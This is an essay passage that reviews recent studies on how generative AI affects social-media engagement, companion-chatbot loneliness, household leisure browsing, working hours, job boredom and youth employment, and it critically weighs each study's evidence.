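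Readers seem to respond at least as well to unlabelled AI-written posts as to other posts. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate how much AI had contributed to 995,629 posts on LinkedIn, a social network for professionals. Among posts by the same author, each increase of 10 percentage points in the estimated AI contribution was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. If that pattern held from 0 to 100 per cent, an entirely AI-written post would get about 16 per cent more than an entirely human one.

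AI-assisted posts were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment or follow. Together with other features of the posts, these differences accounted for 92 per cent of the association between AI use and reactions. People may also have saved AI for the posts they cared about most. Even if AI did increase reactions, people did not necessarily spend more time on LinkedIn.

AI-generated content could also change the collective trap. Allcott and colleagues point out that people first joined social networks to keep up with friends, but now watch more material made by strangers and chosen by an algorithm. A feed generated by AI for one person would contain no news of her friends, so she could leave it without being left out. She would keep watching only if she found it entertaining or hard to stop.

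Companion chatbots, which people talk to much as they would to a friend, could hold attention by offering company. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried one, and about half used one at least a few times a month. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the emotional effects of AI and finds that some people feel supported and less stressed, but others may become dependent or form unhealthy attachments.

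Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues ran a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, published in 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly varied whether people typed to ChatGPT or spoke with it, and whether they discussed personal matters. Those who used it most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the heaviest users would otherwise have called a friend or spent the evening alone.

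## What has AI done to working hours and free time so far?

Someone who has a chatbot draft a letter may spend the time she saves on a game, a coffee break or another letter. Economists have begun to measure how people use the time they save. Nearly all their data come from 2022 to 2025, when people mostly used AI to speed up single tasks. The data therefore show what people and employers do with small savings of time, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if machines did whole jobs.

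### Time saved at home

The best evidence that AI gives people more leisure comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), which used records of what more than 200,000 American households browsed on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. By the end of 2024, about 16 per cent of these households had used ChatGPT on those computers.

Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Someone who has just lost her job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time online, without the chatbot causing the extra browsing. Blank and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect how their browsing changes.

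The study measured households' exposure to ChatGPT from their browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It used a language model to list five main activities for each website and estimate how many of them ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia and the learning site Quizlet scored five out of five, while Facebook and Netflix scored zero. A household's exposure was the share of its browsing time spent on sites scoring four or five, which averaged about 11 per cent.

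More exposed households were more likely to take up ChatGPT. Among households of similar age and income in the same area, their leisure browsing also grew more between 2022 and 2024. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT:

effect on leisure browsing = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

Here 0.019 is the increase in the chance of having used ChatGPT for each unit of exposure, and 0.029 is the increase in leisure browsing. Both exposure and browsing are in logarithms, so an effect of 1.5 (150 log points) means that leisure browsing multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The full results were:

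| Type of site | Change in log points | Browsing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure, such as Facebook and games | 151 | 4.5 |
| Productive, such as search, shopping and education | 1 | 1.0 |
| Mixed, such as YouTube | −29 | 0.75 |
| All sites | 124 | 3.5 |

The changes for productive and mixed sites are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks quicker and that people spent the time they saved on leisure. In the half-hours when households used ChatGPT, they spent 80 per cent of their browsing time on productive sites and less than 8 per cent on leisure sites, so they do not seem to have used it mainly for fun. Adopting ChatGPT reduced the share of browsing time spent on search sites by 18 percentage points and raised the share spent on games by 10 percentage points.

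The table does not fit this explanation well, though. If the extra leisure had come from quicker productive tasks, productive browsing should have fallen, but it stayed the same. Total browsing more than tripled, so the extra hours must have come from something the data do not cover, such as phones, television, sleep or paid work. Some people may only have moved their leisure from one screen to another. They may also have done more productive tasks as each got quicker, much as housewives with washing machines washed more clothes.

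Blank and colleagues use a model to argue that productive tasks got quicker. When rain kept people indoors, each 1 per cent rise in total browsing came with a rise of 1.37 per cent in leisure browsing and 0.93 per cent in productive browsing. By that pattern, productive browsing should have risen by 102 log points when leisure browsing rose by 151, but it rose by only 1. They attribute the gap to ChatGPT and estimate that it made productive tasks 76 to 176 per cent more efficient. But at the edge of the range of assumptions they consider, the gain falls below 2 per cent. The calculation also takes the large rise in total browsing as given.

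That rise is hard to believe. The researchers observed only a small difference between households. Those with one standard deviation more exposure did about 4 per cent more leisure browsing and were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. If those few extra adopters account for the whole 4 per cent, each must have increased their leisure browsing enormously. Any other link between browsing in 2021 and later leisure would inflate the estimate. For example, students who spent 2021 on homework sites may have finished school by 2024 and had more time for games. Blank and colleagues found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes such a link less likely but does not rule it out. Even with sampling error alone, the estimate is consistent with anything from an 11 per cent rise to an eighteenfold rise.

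The estimate also applies only to households that took up ChatGPT because of the kind of browsing they already did, not to those that would have tried it or avoided it regardless. Without data on phone use or time offline, nobody can tell whether these households had more free time overall.

### Time saved at work

Employees have less say than households over how they use saved time, but some seem to keep it for themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh report a survey of 5,512 Korean workers from May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, though about half had saved little or no time. Across all workers, including non-users, the average saving was 1.4 per cent.

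Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is practically zero. The share of the working day that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh attribute this to fixed workloads. A clerk who finishes a daily quota of thirty forms early, for example, gains nothing by processing more.

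They conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, but their figures support a weaker claim. In a forty-hour week, 3.8 per cent is about an hour and a half, while 1.3 per cent is about half an hour. The rest may have gone to other tasks or to leaving earlier. The near-zero correlation is also weak evidence of leisure, because people struggle to remember how much they produced before AI, and their errors would hide a real connection. Over a third of users said their output had fallen, often because they were not yet used to the tools.

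Danish workers gave a different account in a late 2024 survey by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). It covered about 25,000 people in eleven occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including teaching, accounting and software development. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they put saved time into other job tasks, about 30 per cent said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure. People could give more than one answer. The true figure for leisure could be higher, because people may have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks in a survey run with the national statistics office.

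AI created some of the work that filled the time. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 per cent of users had new or additional work because of them. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and rules. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work because of AI, such as detecting homework that pupils had not written themselves.

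Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on either, and the estimates were close to zero even for people who used chatbots every day. In an earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they estimated that users saved 2.8 per cent of their working hours and that only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings, so a worker who became 2.8 per cent more productive would have earned at most 0.2 per cent more.

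The Danish and Korean results can be reconciled, because official records would not show longer coffee breaks, and a saving of 3 or 4 per cent is too small for most employers to turn into a shorter week. In both countries, most of the time that AI saved seems to have stayed within the working day.

### Longer hours in jobs exposed to AI

Some American evidence suggests AI has lengthened the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the American Time Use Survey to compare people in occupations with different exposure to generative AI. Between 2022 and 2023, people at the 75th percentile of exposure came to work 3.75 more hours a week and have 3.85 fewer hours of leisure, relative to those at the 25th. The increase in work appeared only in occupations where people did not already work very long hours.

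An effect this large would be surprising so soon after ChatGPT's release. Even in late 2024, only 28 per cent of Danish workers whose employers did the most to promote chatbots used them daily. If a third of Americans in the more exposed jobs had used AI regularly in 2023, each user would have had to work about eleven extra hours a week to produce the average effect. Jiang and colleagues measured what AI could do in each occupation, not who used it, so their result could reflect some other change in office work after the pandemic. But Humlum and Vestergaard mainly compared users and non-users in the same occupations, so they would have missed an effect that lengthened everyone's hours equally.

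Jiang and colleagues found a smaller effect across all kinds of AI from 2004 to 2023, using patents to judge which occupations each invention could affect. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with about 1.15 more hours of work a week, after accounting for lasting differences between occupations. This estimate is more plausible, but it mostly concerns older technology.

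People mainly lost time for relaxing, socialising and travel, while their screen time hardly changed. Based on the research on leisure luxuries, we would expect people to give up games and television before time with friends. If the finding holds up, people may protect their screen time more than that research implies.

A field study suggests how AI could lengthen the working day. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. Ye observed employees at work for eight months and did more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of the university's business school that employees took on tasks that other people used to do, or that nobody would have attempted before. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and often worked on several things at once. Managers often hadn't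 asked for this extra work.

Ye found that people enjoyed the momentum while they were working with AI, but felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who linked to Ye and Ranganathan's article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, wrote that he had noticed the same effect in himself and found it exhausting. The study is useful evidence about how saved time disappears, but it covers only one technology company, where people are probably unusually keen on AI, and it had no similar company without AI for comparison.

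### Who keeps the saved hour?

Suppose an accountant needs forty hours a week to do her clients' accounts, and AI reduces this to thirty-eight. If she has a fixed salary and workload, and her manager doesn't notice, she can keep the two hours for herself. If she is self-employed and charges by the job, each hour now earns her more. That gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect), but it also lets her earn the same income in less time (the income effect). Jiang and colleagues found that both hours and hourly pay were higher in jobs where AI mostly helped people instead of replacing them, which suggests that some people worked longer because it paid better.

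Her manager may notice, however, especially if AI also makes it easier to monitor her. Jiang and colleagues tested this using the move to remote work in 2020. For occupations that people could do from home, they had a language model rate how much AI could help employers monitor workers. After 2020, the working week of employees at the 75th percentile of this rating grew by 2.2 hours relative to that of employees at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no employer watching them, showed no such change. This makes monitoring a more convincing explanation, although the researchers did not observe which employers had installed monitoring software.

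The leisure that Korean workers gained may therefore not last. A clerk who finishes early can relax only while her employer thinks the work takes all day. If software shows that it takes six hours, the employer can add two more.

AI was associated with a smaller increase in working hours where employers were competing hard for staff. Jiang and colleagues found a difference of 0.75 hours a week when they measured competition by how many employers shared the local jobs in an occupation, and 2.9 hours when they measured it by the number of vacancies. Workers who can easily find another job are in a better position to insist on higher pay or reasonable hours.

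Competition for customers has the opposite effect. If every accountancy firm in town has the same software, each may have to cut its prices or promise faster service, and the clients get most of the benefit. A firm with few rivals has more to share with its staff, though it may choose not to. In less competitive industries, weekly hours rose by 0.6 hours less on one measure, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 1.55 hours less on another.

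This can happen without anybody intending a longer working week. The accountant's firm may be responding to its rivals, and she may take on extra clients because she has time for them. But this pattern suggests that AI would be more likely to shorten hours where workers can bargain for it, as they did in the decades when the working week fell fastest.

### Does AI make the rest of the job more boring?

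AI could take over the dull parts of a job or the interesting ones. Under Westgate and Wilson's theory, an office clerk who no longer types up minutes may be less bored, while a translator who now only checks a machine's work may be bored because checking is too easy to hold her attention.

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues report four online experiments with about 3,500 people. Some participants did a task with AI, such as writing an email, and then did a different task alone. AI improved their work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. Working alone again, they felt more in control but also less motivated and more bored. The experiments are weak evidence about jobs in which AI is always available, because the tasks were short and done for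 strangers, and the boredom came from losing the AI's help.

Suh and Oh asked Korean workers which of their tasks gave them a sense of fulfilment or achievement. People who used AI spent a larger share of their time on these tasks in some occupations and a smaller share in others. Users who saved more time were generally more satisfied with their work, even when their output was the same. Each 10 per cent of working time saved went with a rise of about 0.4 points in satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5.

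In the earlier version of the Danish research, users mentioned greater job satisfaction less often than any other benefit. About 31 per cent of software developers who used chatbots reported it, compared with 13 per cent of journalists. So far, AI has not made work clearly more or less boring overall, and the effect probably depends on which tasks it takes over.

### Fewer jobs for young people

The evidence on whether AI has cost people their jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs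 with little exposure to AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopted AI and then stopped hiring beginners. Firms could still have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, or a general slowdown in hiring could have affected young people. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do many of the longer tasks that firms give to junior staff.

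If AI caused part of the decline, it has so far reduced work mainly by keeping some young people out of jobs, while most people with jobs work about as long as before. A graduate who cannot find a first job has plenty of free time but no salary, and usually no income from AI to replace it.
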